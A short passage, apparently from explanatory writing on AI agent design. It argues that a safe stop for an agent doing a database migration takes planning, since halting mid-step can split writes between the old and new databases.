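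Meeting the duty to provide a safe stop also takes more planning than adding a button to the screen. If the administrator stops the database move after step 9, the company can reopen with the old database, but if she stops it halfway through step 10, some programs may write orders to the old database while others write to the new one. The system's builders have to decide in advance where the agent may halt and which steps it must finish or reverse first.
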